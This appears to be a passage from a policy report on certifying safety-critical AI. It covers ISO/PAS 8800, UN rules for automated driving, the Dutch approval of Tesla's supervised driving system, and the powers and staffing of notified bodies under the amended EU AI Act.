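The certificate closest to the pedestrian example went to Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the certifier TÜV SÜD confirmed in October 2026 that Mobileye's process for developing emergency braking complies with ISO 21448. The auditors examined how Mobileye identifies and reduces risks, including risks from the limits of its sensors and perception software. A buyer can conclude that Mobileye looks for triggering conditions systematically,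 but the announcement does not include a figure for how many pedestrians the system misses.

Some certificates do cover products. Design & Reuse's *VeriSilicon's NPU IP VIP9000NanoOi-FS has achieved ISO 26262 ASIL B certification* (2025) reports the certification of a chip design for running neural networks. The certificate is relevant to hardware faults but not to the accuracy of whatever network a customer loads onto the chip. The chip-design company Synopsys also advertises an "ASIL D Ready" compiler, which translates networks into instructions for its processors, but even a good compiler preserves a network's mistakes along with the rest of its behaviour.

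In March 2026 Synopsys announced what it called the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, again from SGS-TÜV Saar. The product is a circuit design that protects data travelling between a car's sensors and processors. *World First* (Suriyanarayanan, 2026) argues that the document focuses on "verified product behavior, not just development processes". The certified behaviour is that data arrives unaltered and on time, which a braking system needs. The circuit contains no trained model, so the certificate does not cover errors such as failing to recognise a pedestrian.

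None of these certificates gives an error rate for a trained network. That may change, since SGS's *Introducing ISO PAS 8800 Functional Safety for AI in Road Vehicles* (2025) offers certification of products, processes and staff, and TÜV Rheinland also sells product assessments. SGS-TÜV Saar and TÜV Rheinland have an interest in a broad reading of ISO PAS 8800, because both helped to develop it and now sell audits and training for it. TÜV Rheinland tells potential customers that the specification's requirements "are not always clearly defined". Unclear requirements give customers a reason to buy advice, but they also make it doubtful that two certifiers would reach the same verdict.

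### Whether a process can limit what a network does

Critics object that a carefully managed process can still produce a network that misses too many people. Salay and colleagues doubted in 2017 that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for the higher integrity levels. They recommended safeguards outside the network, such as a second detector with a different model and different training data, or conventional code that permits only manoeuvres known to be safe. A second detector, like the radar monitor described earlier, helps only if it doesn't miss the same people as the first.

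ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the existing standards do not provide this division for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over. If so, a team could follow every step of the life cycle and carefully verify the detector against a target error rate that has no sound connection to the number of people the car might injure.

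*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tried to build a safety argument for a vehicle that uses a large language model, with delayed steering as the hazard. It found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. These gaps matter less for a small pedestrian detector, because engineers can measure its response time and it outputs only rectangles.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no error rate for neural networks. Its introduction says that AI has so many uses in vehicles, and the technology changes so quickly, that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document focuses instead on principles for an assurance argument that each project must write for itself. The variety of uses and the pace of change are good reasons not to set a single error rate for every network in a car, but weaker reasons not to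 set one for a common, well-defined task such as emergency braking for pedestrians.

A group led by Chinese and American experts plans to go further with an international standard that sets quantitative safety indicators, according to Wang (2026) in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*. Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute cites a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident in 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. If ten subsystems shared it equally, each could fail once in 100,000 hours, and a manufacturer would need 300,000 failure-free hours to confirm that rate for one subsystem. The overall limit is 10,000 times less strict than the hardware target at ASIL D. It would give assessors a number to check, though its meaning will depend on what the standard counts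 as an incident.

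## How authorities approve vehicles whose driving is learned

A carmaker may ignore the ISO standards, but in Europe it cannot sell a new type of car until a national authority has approved it. The AI Act has little influence on that decision. Jacobs and colleagues point out that no assessment procedure for the Act's requirements currently applies to vehicles, because the Act lists vehicle law in a separate part of its annex. The Act only obliges the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. An assessor who wants to see a carmaker's training data must therefore rely on powers under vehicle law.

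The main EU vehicle law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, brings into EU law the technical regulations that countries negotiate under a 1958 UN agreement (European Commission, 2025). Technical services test vehicles against these rules. Vroegop (2024), an adviser at the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, writes in slides that the behaviour of automated vehicles should also be predictable and explainable.

### What assessors do under the existing rules

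Three sets of rules cover most systems that steer, brake and accelerate a car.

| Rules | Systems covered | The driver's role |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (2020) | Automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024) | Assistance systems that control both speed and steering | Must watch the road and remains responsible |
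| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles on fixed routes, and automated parking | None while the system drives |

The assessor first audits the manufacturer's safety management system, asking who identifies hazards, who can stop a release, and how reports of near misses get back to the developers. The assessor then reviews the manufacturer's safety case or an equivalent file, checks parts of it in depth, and can ask for tests in which a sensor or another component is deliberately made to fail. Track tests and drives on public roads follow. After approval, the manufacturer has to report how the system performs in use.

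Some of the track tests have real pass marks. Under Regulation 157, for example, a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts into its lane if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for the delay before the brakes act. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. The technical service picks the exact speeds and distances, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for one particular run. The original version also required the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

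The medical questionnaires and ISO/PAS 8800 lack numbers like these. But these numbers apply to the whole car and to a small set of staged situations. If a car brakes for the test dummy, that shows its detector recognises that dummy in the lighting and on the track used for the test.

For fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426 mentions one death in 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion for acceptable risk, although the manufacturer may justify another. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 30 million hours without a death. The regulation, as adopted, allows a manufacturer to register 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. If all 1,500 drove for 12 hours a day, reaching 30 million hours would take them more than four and a half years. An authority that has to decide before the vehicles go on sale must therefore rely mostly on the safety case and simulation. The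 regulation has a separate part on judging whether a simulation is credible.

Regulation 157 also requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448, and to understand how these relate to cybersecurity. The requirement does not mention machine learning, so an assessor can satisfy it without having examined a training set.

### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries with other systems, including the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements for manufacturers: an audited safety management system, credible test environments, continuous monitoring after sale,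 a device that records safety data, and an automated system that drives at least as well as a competent human.

The rules set no numerical threshold for a "competent human". The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley makes the same point in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This approach leaves far more to the assessor's judgement than the cut-in formula of Regulation 157 does. The change is understandable, because no list of staged manoeuvres could cover everything a driverless car meets in a city.

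Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date probably applies to Regulation 185, since regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take effect some months after adoption. The first assessors to use the regulation may have no agreed guidance. A draft guide covers safety cases, simulation and the authority's own confirmatory tests, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the vote on it was not expected before March.

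The regulations contain little that is specific to AI. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, calls the approach "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A system built from neural networks must therefore meet the same requirements as one built from written rules. The draft contained a statement on the use of AI, and in December 2025 the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers submitted a paper on clarifying it, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). A separate UN group is compiling definitions, examples of use and a reference document on AI in vehicles. The group plans to submit the document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so assessors will probably start applying the driving rules before they have it.

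A technology-neutral rule about behaviour stays valid when engineers change the technology. But it doesn't specifically require the extra evidence that learned components need and hand-written code doesn't, such as where the training data came from. The general duty to provide a convincing safety case may cover this evidence, but only if the assessor thinks to ask for it.

### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

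The most closely watched approval of learned driving so far is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The car steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary streets while the driver watches with hands off the wheel. Recent versions rely on end-to-end neural networks, which turn camera images into driving commands with few hand-written rules. Such designs are the hardest to fit into ISO 26262. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla describes the system as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data".

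On 10 April 2026, RDW became the first European authority to approve the system. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the system did not fully comply with UN Regulation 171. RDW therefore used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The Finnish transport agency Traficom explains that the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. The approval is provisional and at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other member states may accept it, and the European Commission can authorise it for the whole EU if enough of them vote in favour.

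The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, wrote to RDW six days later, objecting in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171. Any exemption for new technology goes beyond the existing rules, so the authority has no agreed set of tests for the extra functions and must decide for itself what counts as equivalent safety.

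According to Electrek, the testing programme for FSD Supervised covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 track scenarios, and Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the distance as 1.8 million kilometres. According to the document, RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment over 18 months. This took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

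RDW compared European test vehicles that used the system with recent Teslas that did not have it. Comparing vehicles of the same make removes differences in brakes and crash protection, but not differences between drivers. If trained testers drove the test vehicles and ordinary owners drove the others, the testers' alertness could account for a better record. In its explanation, RDW gives no crash rates for either group and doesn't say who drove. It notes that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information, which limits what it can publish.

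In June the evidence became a political issue. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, writes that Tesla had given the Dutch and Swedish authorities its own safety statistics, and that ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted were critical of them. The responsible minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to reopen the approval and denied that RDW had based it on those statistics (Sterling, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*). RDW also rejected the claim that Tesla had misled it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have seen the statistics the researchers criticised but not the comparison RDW says it used.

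RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had by then driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define a relevant incident or say whether the system was switched on for the whole distance. Even on a favourable reading, the distance is too short to show much about the risk of death. Roughly one person dies on Dutch roads for every 200 million kilometres driven by motor vehicles. If the system had doubled that risk, there would still have been a 79% chance of no deaths in 24 million kilometres. The statement is better evidence about minor collisions, which are much more common, provided that RDW counts them.

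RDW's wording also became more cautious. In its statement on the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but after the debate in June it wrote "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test. Both times it cited the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason.

### The other member states

Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval by mid-June. Jakobi counted twelve countries by 2 December, most recently Italy, but not Germany. Traficom said it was assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions in particular. Checking local conditions is sensible for any trained network, and 18 months of tests centred on the Netherlands may include little driving on packed snow.

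France was among the strongest critics. It first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced its own tests in September. On 4 December its transport minister said France would vote in favour at the committee meeting on 15 December, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of the population, so they could have blocked approval with the help of a few smaller countries. If the committee rejects the proposal, the national approvals lapse after six months.

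Tesla made several changes to win over the critics. Drivers could originally let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The maximum is now 10%, which lowers the top speed on an 80 km/h road from 120 to 88 km/h, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW announced its approval of the lower margin on 3 November. Drivers have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the car warns them sooner when they stop paying attention. Tesla also dropped the old name, which suggested that the car drives itself.

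These changes limit what the network may do and how far the driver may rely on it. The speed margin, for example, needs only a few lines of ordinary code. The governments negotiated over the parts of the system that they could specify, and none of the published changes concerns how well the network recognises what is on the road.

### The American approach

Tesla needed no such permission in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator acts afterwards. It began releasing the system to drivers there in 2020. Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) mentions federal investigations after crashes and reports of traffic violations. RDW stresses that the American and European versions differ, so the American record is not direct evidence about the European version.

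The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation into traffic violations in October 2025. It covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla with the system engaged entered a junction against a red light. In other cases, cars crossed into oncoming lanes or turned the wrong way into a street. The investigation concerns learned behaviour because, in recent versions, no programmer wrote a rule that makes the car stop at a red light.

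Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. A car that obeys thousands of traffic lights can evidently fail repeatedly at a particular one, and approval tests could easily miss this. If one junction in 10,000 causes trouble, a tester who drives through 1,000 random junctions has less than a 10% chance of encountering it. Data from 1.8 million kilometres would cover many more junctions, but would reveal the fault only if somebody examined why the driver had braked.

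The American system finds such faults through public use, which involves millions of cars and some injuries. Europe accepts a long delay to find some of them earlier. European authorities also depend on reports from the road, and RDW currently requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. The new UN text may bring the two systems a little closer. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the American representative said the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment. If NHTSA adopted it, manufacturers might have to prepare a safety case, but this alone would not create approval before sale.

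### What the approval established about the network

RDW did more independent testing than reviewers of medical software usually do, since those reviewers rarely run the model. If the system had completed 3,000 hours of tests without a dangerous failure, RDW could conclude with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in 1,000 hours under similar conditions. RDW tested the complete car, so its results cover the cameras, brakes and driver monitoring, which a test of the network alone would leave out.

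But in its two public statements, RDW does not mention neural networks, training data or how often the system overlooks a pedestrian. It may have examined all of these in confidence. It described assessing a car with an attentive driver, and nobody can tell from the safety of that combination how good the network is.

Suppose one network makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres, and drivers correct all but one in 10,000 of these mistakes. A second network makes one every 10,000 kilometres, but its drivers have learned to trust it and miss one in 1,000. Both cars crash once every 10 million kilometres, so an authority that looks only at crashes cannot tell that the second network makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes.

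It could do so by counting how often drivers had to step in. In 1.8 million kilometres, the first network would make about 1,800 dangerous mistakes and the second about 180, a difference too large to be due to chance. Somebody would have to review the recordings, because drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. Tesla and RDW may have made such a count, but RDW does not mention one in its account. For a supervised system, the total crash rate may be enough to justify approval, as long as drivers stay attentive. Under Regulation 185, there will be no driver to correct the mistakes, so a car using the first network would be in danger about every 1,000 kilometres.

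## Legal powers, staff and standards of notified bodies under the AI Act

RDW relied on vehicle law when it spent 3,000 hours testing Tesla's system. Notified bodies for lifts, protective equipment and medical devices will be able to rely on the AI Act, which gives them an explicit right to see the data used to develop a network. The Act's duties for these products begin on 2 August 2028. Their practical effect will depend on how many bodies have been designated by then, whom they employ, and whether the standards are finished.

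### What the AI Act adds to a product assessment

Article 43(3) of the Act, which the European Parliament and Council rewrote in July 2026, governs how a notified body assesses high-risk AI in a regulated product. The manufacturer still follows the procedure in the product's own law, so the maker of the program that looks for brain bleeds would apply to a medical notified body as before. In addition to what that law requires, the body must check the AI system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also audit the manufacturer's quality management system against the Act.

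The article applies several points from Annex VII, which sets out the Act's own procedure for outside assessment. The table summarises them from the European Commission's *Annex 7*.

| Point in Annex VII | What the notified body does or may demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Audits the quality management system | |
| 4.3 | Examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and test data | Only where relevant and necessary for the task |
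| 4.4 | Demands further evidence or tests, and runs its own tests if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory | |
| 4.5 | Examines the trained model, including its parameters | Only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have failed |
| 4.6, fifth paragraph | Explains what was wrong with the training data if it refuses a certificate for that reason; the manufacturer must retrain before applying again | |
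| 5 | Keeps the quality system under surveillance through periodic audits, and may run further tests | |

With these powers, a reviewer of the bleeding program could ask for the training and test scans and look for patients who appear in both. If the results for small bleeds looked doubtful, the body could order a new test or run one itself. The Act doesn't supply independent scans, so a body running its own test would have to find them.

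Despite the limit on access to the model, a notified body can test the finished product on its own scans without the weights, and the RoMA stability test needs only the network's confidence scores. Formal verification needs the weights, as do the most effective searches for tiny changes to an image that reverse the network's output. Unless the manufacturer cooperates, a body can use these methods only as a last resort.

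The rule on retraining could be the strongest of the new powers. A manufacturer can answer most criticisms of its file by writing a better justification, but if the notified body refuses a certificate because of the training data, the manufacturer has to retrain the network. The body might refuse the bleeding program, for example, if nearly all the scans used to train it came from one make of scanner. The Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but gives no figure, so the body would have to defend its refusal by argument.

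### What the manufacturer has to hand over

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the list of what the technical documentation must contain. The manufacturer must describe where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what the system is designed to optimise. It must also report accuracy for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, supply dated and signed test reports, and explain why its performance measures suit the system. The list gives assessors detailed information to examine but sets no minimum result that the system must achieve.

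The European Parliament and Council allow small and medium-sized companies, and firms slightly larger than those, to submit less information by using a simplified form. The Commission has to draw up this form, and notified bodies must accept it. About 90% of medical notified bodies' clients are small or medium-sized, so the simplified form could become the usual one for medical AI. A reviewer who finds that it gives too little information can still ask for more evidence under point 4.4, but this adds another round of questions.

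Some manufacturers lack the training data because they bought the network from a supplier. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. If a device maker builds on an open-source network that a university trained years ago, the university has no duty under this rule to provide the training images. The notified body may then be able to see only the data that the device maker added.

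### The dispute over data sets

The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have taken these powers from notified bodies before they could use them. It kept the audit of the quality system but removed the references to points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 and to the paragraph on retraining. BSI objected that bodies would "no longer be allowed to review or test datasets" for AI in regulated products.

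That reading was probably too strong, because removing an explicit right is different from imposing a ban, and device law would still have let a body ask for further tests. But a manufacturer that wanted to keep its scans private could have argued that legislators had deliberately removed the right, and a body that depends on the manufacturer for its fee might not have contested this.

BSI asked legislators to restore all four references, and the final law does. Jacobs and colleagues had criticised the same deletion from the accreditors' side. The result suits both the certifiers, who can charge for the extra work, and the critics who complained that certifiers assess mainly paperwork. How often bodies will examine the data is uncertain, because they have a right to it only where access is relevant and necessary, and a body can decide that the written documentation is enough.

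### Who may carry out the assessment

A notified body that works under a product law may temporarily assess AI in products covered by that law without a designation under the AI Act. It may do so only if its authority checked its independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence against the Act's criteria when notifying it under the product law.

The Act requires staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data, but according to BSI, the authorities that designated medical bodies did not check for this. On a strict reading of the requirement, very few medical bodies qualify for the temporary power. An authority could instead accept a body's existing approval for medical software as sufficient, but the check would then show little about its staff's experience with neural networks.

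The dates create a second difficulty.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended Act takes effect, and the temporary power begins |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining the Act with product laws |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing bodies to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties begin for AI in regulated products |

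According to the law's preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then end in January 2028, six months before any manufacturer needs the assessment. Article 43(3) sets no end date and only requires the bodies to apply by 28 January. On that wording, a body that applied in time could perhaps continue while its authority considered the application. The article carries more legal weight than the preamble, but a new annex to the same law allows only bodies designated under the Act to carry out these assessments. BSI had asked legislators to clarify what bodies may do during the 18 months, but the final text is still ambiguous.

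Under the amended Act, existing bodies seeking a full designation can make a single application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and their product law, but only if the product law provides for this. BSI points out that the Medical Device Regulation does not, because an application under it covers only the activities defined in that Regulation. Medical bodies cannot use the single application until legislators change device law. They can reuse their existing documents and certificates, which partly meets BSI's wish for a scope extension instead of a complete new designation.

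### Codes for different kinds of AI

Annex XIV of the amended Act lists codes that define what each body may assess. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to types of AI technology. A body assessing the bleeding program would need the codes for medical devices and for AI that processes images and video. A body assessing the motorcyclist's airbag vest would need the codes for protective equipment and for AI that processes signals and audio. The remaining technology codes cover structured data, text, systems that learn from their environment, generative AI, older rule-based systems, and emerging technologies such as AI agents.

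The codes improve on the existing medical codes for software, which nearly every body holds. An authority will have to decide specifically whether a body can assess image networks, and a manufacturer will be able to look up that decision before it applies. But one code covers everything from a program that sorts photographs of moles to one that follows a surgeon's instruments on video. The annex also does not specify how an authority should test an applicant's knowledge. One authority might ask reviewers to find the faults in a sample file, while another might accept their university degrees. When the European Commission proposed the amendments, it promised guidelines on the competences and designation of these bodies, and these guidelines could reduce such differences.

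### Machinery leaves the system, and medical devices may follow

The codes for product laws start at number two because legislators removed the first law on the list, the Machinery Regulation. Machinery now falls in the same group as cars, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on the AI system, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

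Some robot arms stop when a camera network detects a worker's hand. The new rules should oblige the manufacturer of such an arm to use suitable data and achieve appropriate accuracy, much as the AI Act would have done. However, the instructions to the Commission do not mention Annex VII or the Act's criteria for assessors' competence. They also allow the Commission to change only the annex of the Machinery Regulation that contains the safety requirements, not the assessment procedures. A body that assesses the arm may therefore have to obtain the training data through its general powers under machinery law, and it will not need a designation for image networks. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027, about 18 months before the deadline for its AI requirements.

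The Commission's pending reform of device law would make a similar change for medical devices. Team-NB assumed in May that the change would make little difference to developers, because legislators would transfer the AI requirements into device law. The proposal, as the Petrie-Flom Center describes it, does not guarantee this transfer. BSI opposed the change, saying it would reduce the role of harmonised standards and notified bodies and depend too much on later amendments by the Commission.

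A notified body for medical devices that prepares for an AI Act designation in 2027 could find a year later that it does not need one. It would have wasted the cost of the application, though not the money spent on machine-learning specialists, since medical bodies already review trained models. A small body therefore has good reason to wait for the Parliament's vote on the reform. If many bodies wait, few will be ready should medical devices stay under the Act.

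### Authorities and designations so far

A body cannot obtain a designation until its country has a notifying authority to grant it. Member states had to appoint these authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had none of these.

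The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Several of the largest certifiers are based elsewhere. BSI's notified body for the EU is in Amsterdam, and the Dutch government published its draft law only in April 2026. The big TÜV companies are in Germany. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports that the upper house there cleared the national law in July, so the count has probably risen since June.

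The nine countries also chose different kinds of authority. Denmark gave the task to its Agency for Digital Government and Hungary to its accreditation authority, while Ireland divided it among four organisations, including its regulator of medicines and medical devices. A digital agency may understand neural networks but have little experience of supervising certifiers, and a medical regulator may have the opposite problem. In October 2025 Team-NB warned that differences between authorities would put some bodies and manufacturers at a disadvantage.

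In May, Team-NB forecast that the designation of medical bodies might not begin until early 2027, because further legal acts were needed at both EU and national level. If the forecast is right, no medical body will hold an AI Act designation at the end of 2026. But one of the things Team-NB was waiting for, the list of codes, became law in July, so authorities in the nine countries may be able to start a little earlier.

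Experience with medical device law suggests that designation under the AI Act will be slow. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025*, there were 18 designated bodies under the Medical Device Regulation in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 52 in 2025. The Regulation began to apply in May 2021, and by the end of that year fewer than half of today's bodies had been designated. Designation under the AI Act should take less time, since authorities already know the applicants. But if the number of bodies grew at a similar rate, most would be designated after the Act's duties had begun to apply.

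### Applications, certificates and waiting times

Detailed workload figures are available only for medical notified bodies. The Commission paid for regular surveys, and all 53 bodies for medical devices and laboratory diagnostics answered the latest. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives the results up to 28 February 2026. For medical devices alone, manufacturers had submitted 31,902 applications since the bodies were designated, and the bodies had issued about 18,000 certificates.

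The difference between the number of applications and the number of certificates is nearly 14,000, but it does not measure the backlog. The applications include those that bodies refused, those that manufacturers withdrew or moved to another body, and 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate. A manufacturer that has asked for three changes to its one certificate may count as four applications and one certificate, even if every request is settled. The difference can also understate the backlog, because one application can lead to two certificates, one for the quality system and one for the product. Bodies also sometimes change how they count. The published results do not give the number of open cases or separate AI devices from the rest.

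Of the bodies that had issued certificates covering both the quality system and a product, 51% said a new certificate usually took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and 31% said 19 to 24 months. In about two-thirds of cases, the contract was signed within two months of the application. If certification takes 13 to 18 months and the AI assessment fits into that schedule, a manufacturer that wants a certificate for a new device by 2 August 2028 would need to sign a contract between February and July 2027. Team-NB expects authorities to have only just started designating bodies at that time. Manufacturers with a product already on the market have more time, because the Act exempts it until its design changes significantly.

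Much of the delay comes from manufacturers. Only 14 of the 52 bodies for medical devices said more than half of the files they received were complete. In the previous survey, 48 of the 52 said manufacturers had asked to submit documentation later than planned, and 20 of these said it happened with more than half of the files. The AI Act will add a long list of required documents to these files, which are often already incomplete.

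Some evidence also points against a general shortage of bodies. In December 2025, 48 of the 52 were accepting new clients. Bodies had refused 989 applications, about 3% of the total. They cited a lack of resources 30 times, compared with 156 times for products outside their designation and 131 times for incomplete applications. Refusals over designation are a concern for AI, because a body without the code for image networks will have to turn away the bleeding program even if it has staff available.

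In May 2026 the Commission also issued common procedures for medical notified bodies. *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they set timelines and rules for pausing them. Deadlines should help manufacturers who have waited two years for a certificate. They could also discourage a reviewer from ordering a new test of a network, unless the time spent collecting scans doesn't count toward the deadline.

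### How many people can assess a network

At the end of 2025, the 53 bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff working on assessments, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. Of these, 3,765 were employees and 1,132 were external contractors. The institute's survey counted 854 people with relevant clinical expertise, but neither its published results nor Team-NB's survey of its own members includes a figure for machine-learning expertise.

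The two surveys seem to conflict on whether the workforce is growing. Team-NB's 41 members reported that the number of assessment employees fell by 8% in 2025, the first fall in more than ten years, and the number of contractors by 21%. The Austrian institute found 4% more employees and 11% fewer contractors than in June 2025. Its survey covered more bodies and only half the year, so both results may be right. Both surveys show a fall in contractors, which matters because hiring an outside expert for a few days is the easiest way for a small body to obtain knowledge of AI.

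Most notified bodies are small. Half of Team-NB's members have no more than 22 full-time assessment employees, and 33 of the 41 had issued fewer than 300 certificates under the device laws by the end of 2025. Two had issued more than 1,000.

Two of the largest certifiers described their recruiting at a 2025 conference covered in RAPS's *Euro Convergence*. Sarah Mathew, who leads BSI's work on AI regulation, said BSI had been hiring AI experts as reviewers since 2021, that "everyone is struggling to get talent for data scientists, machine learning experts", and that costs would rise. Marco Caproni of TÜV SÜD said his company was hiring software and AI specialists and teaching them about medical devices. Both have an interest in explaining why certification will cost more, but BSI also has to compete for these people with technology companies that can pay them better.

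Koen Cobbaert of the manufacturer Philips told the same audience that only 20 of Team-NB's then 44 members were interested in an AI Act designation. He expected the market to become more concentrated. If the other 24 are not designated, their clients will need a new notified body for any high-risk AI product. The survey came before the 2026 amendments, and some bodies may have changed their minds.

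A rough calculation suggests that notified bodies would need few AI specialists in total. If manufacturers submit 1,000 AI devices a year and each AI review takes two days, as the BSI specialists Doerge and Pérez Ruiz reported for an initial review, ten people working 200 days a year could do them all. If reviewers also examined the data sets and repeated the main tests, and needed ten days for each device, the work would take 50 people, or about 1% of the bodies' present assessment staff.

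Spreading those specialists over dozens of organisations is difficult. A body with 22 assessors might receive three AI applications a year, involving images, heart signals and text. For perhaps 30 days of work in total, it needs someone who can judge each application, and preferably a colleague who can check that person's work. Sharing specialists would be cheaper, but the bodies sharing them are also competitors. Concentrating the work in 20 larger bodies would solve the same problem, but manufacturers would have less choice.

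Team-NB has suggested another way to reduce the cost. In its October 2025 letter to the Commission, it complained about the expense of keeping specialists qualified and questioned how detailed the qualification requirements need to be. Some of those requirements may well be excessive, but the formal qualifications are one of the few things an outsider can check, because there is no published count of AI specialists and no test of what they can do.

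### The unfinished standards

The European standards bodies are writing more than a dozen standards to support the AI Act. Delays to these standards were one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties on high-risk AI.

The delay gives notified bodies more work. Some manufacturers could otherwise avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, but they will need one until such standards, or technical specifications adopted by the Commission, also cover the Act's requirements for AI. Until then, notified bodies have no standard to apply, so each manufacturer has to describe its own way of meeting the requirements and the reviewer has to judge each one separately. Team-NB expects this to make assessments more complex.

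The drafts furthest along in 2025 will help with only part of the work. Cobbaert said the first two to reach a ballot dealt with quality management and risk management. The quality management draft went out for public comment in October 2025. An auditor can use it to check whether a company controls its training data and investigates complaints, but a quality management standard doesn't limit how many bleeds a program may miss. Under a risk management standard, the manufacturer normally decides what level of risk is acceptable, as with ISO 14971.

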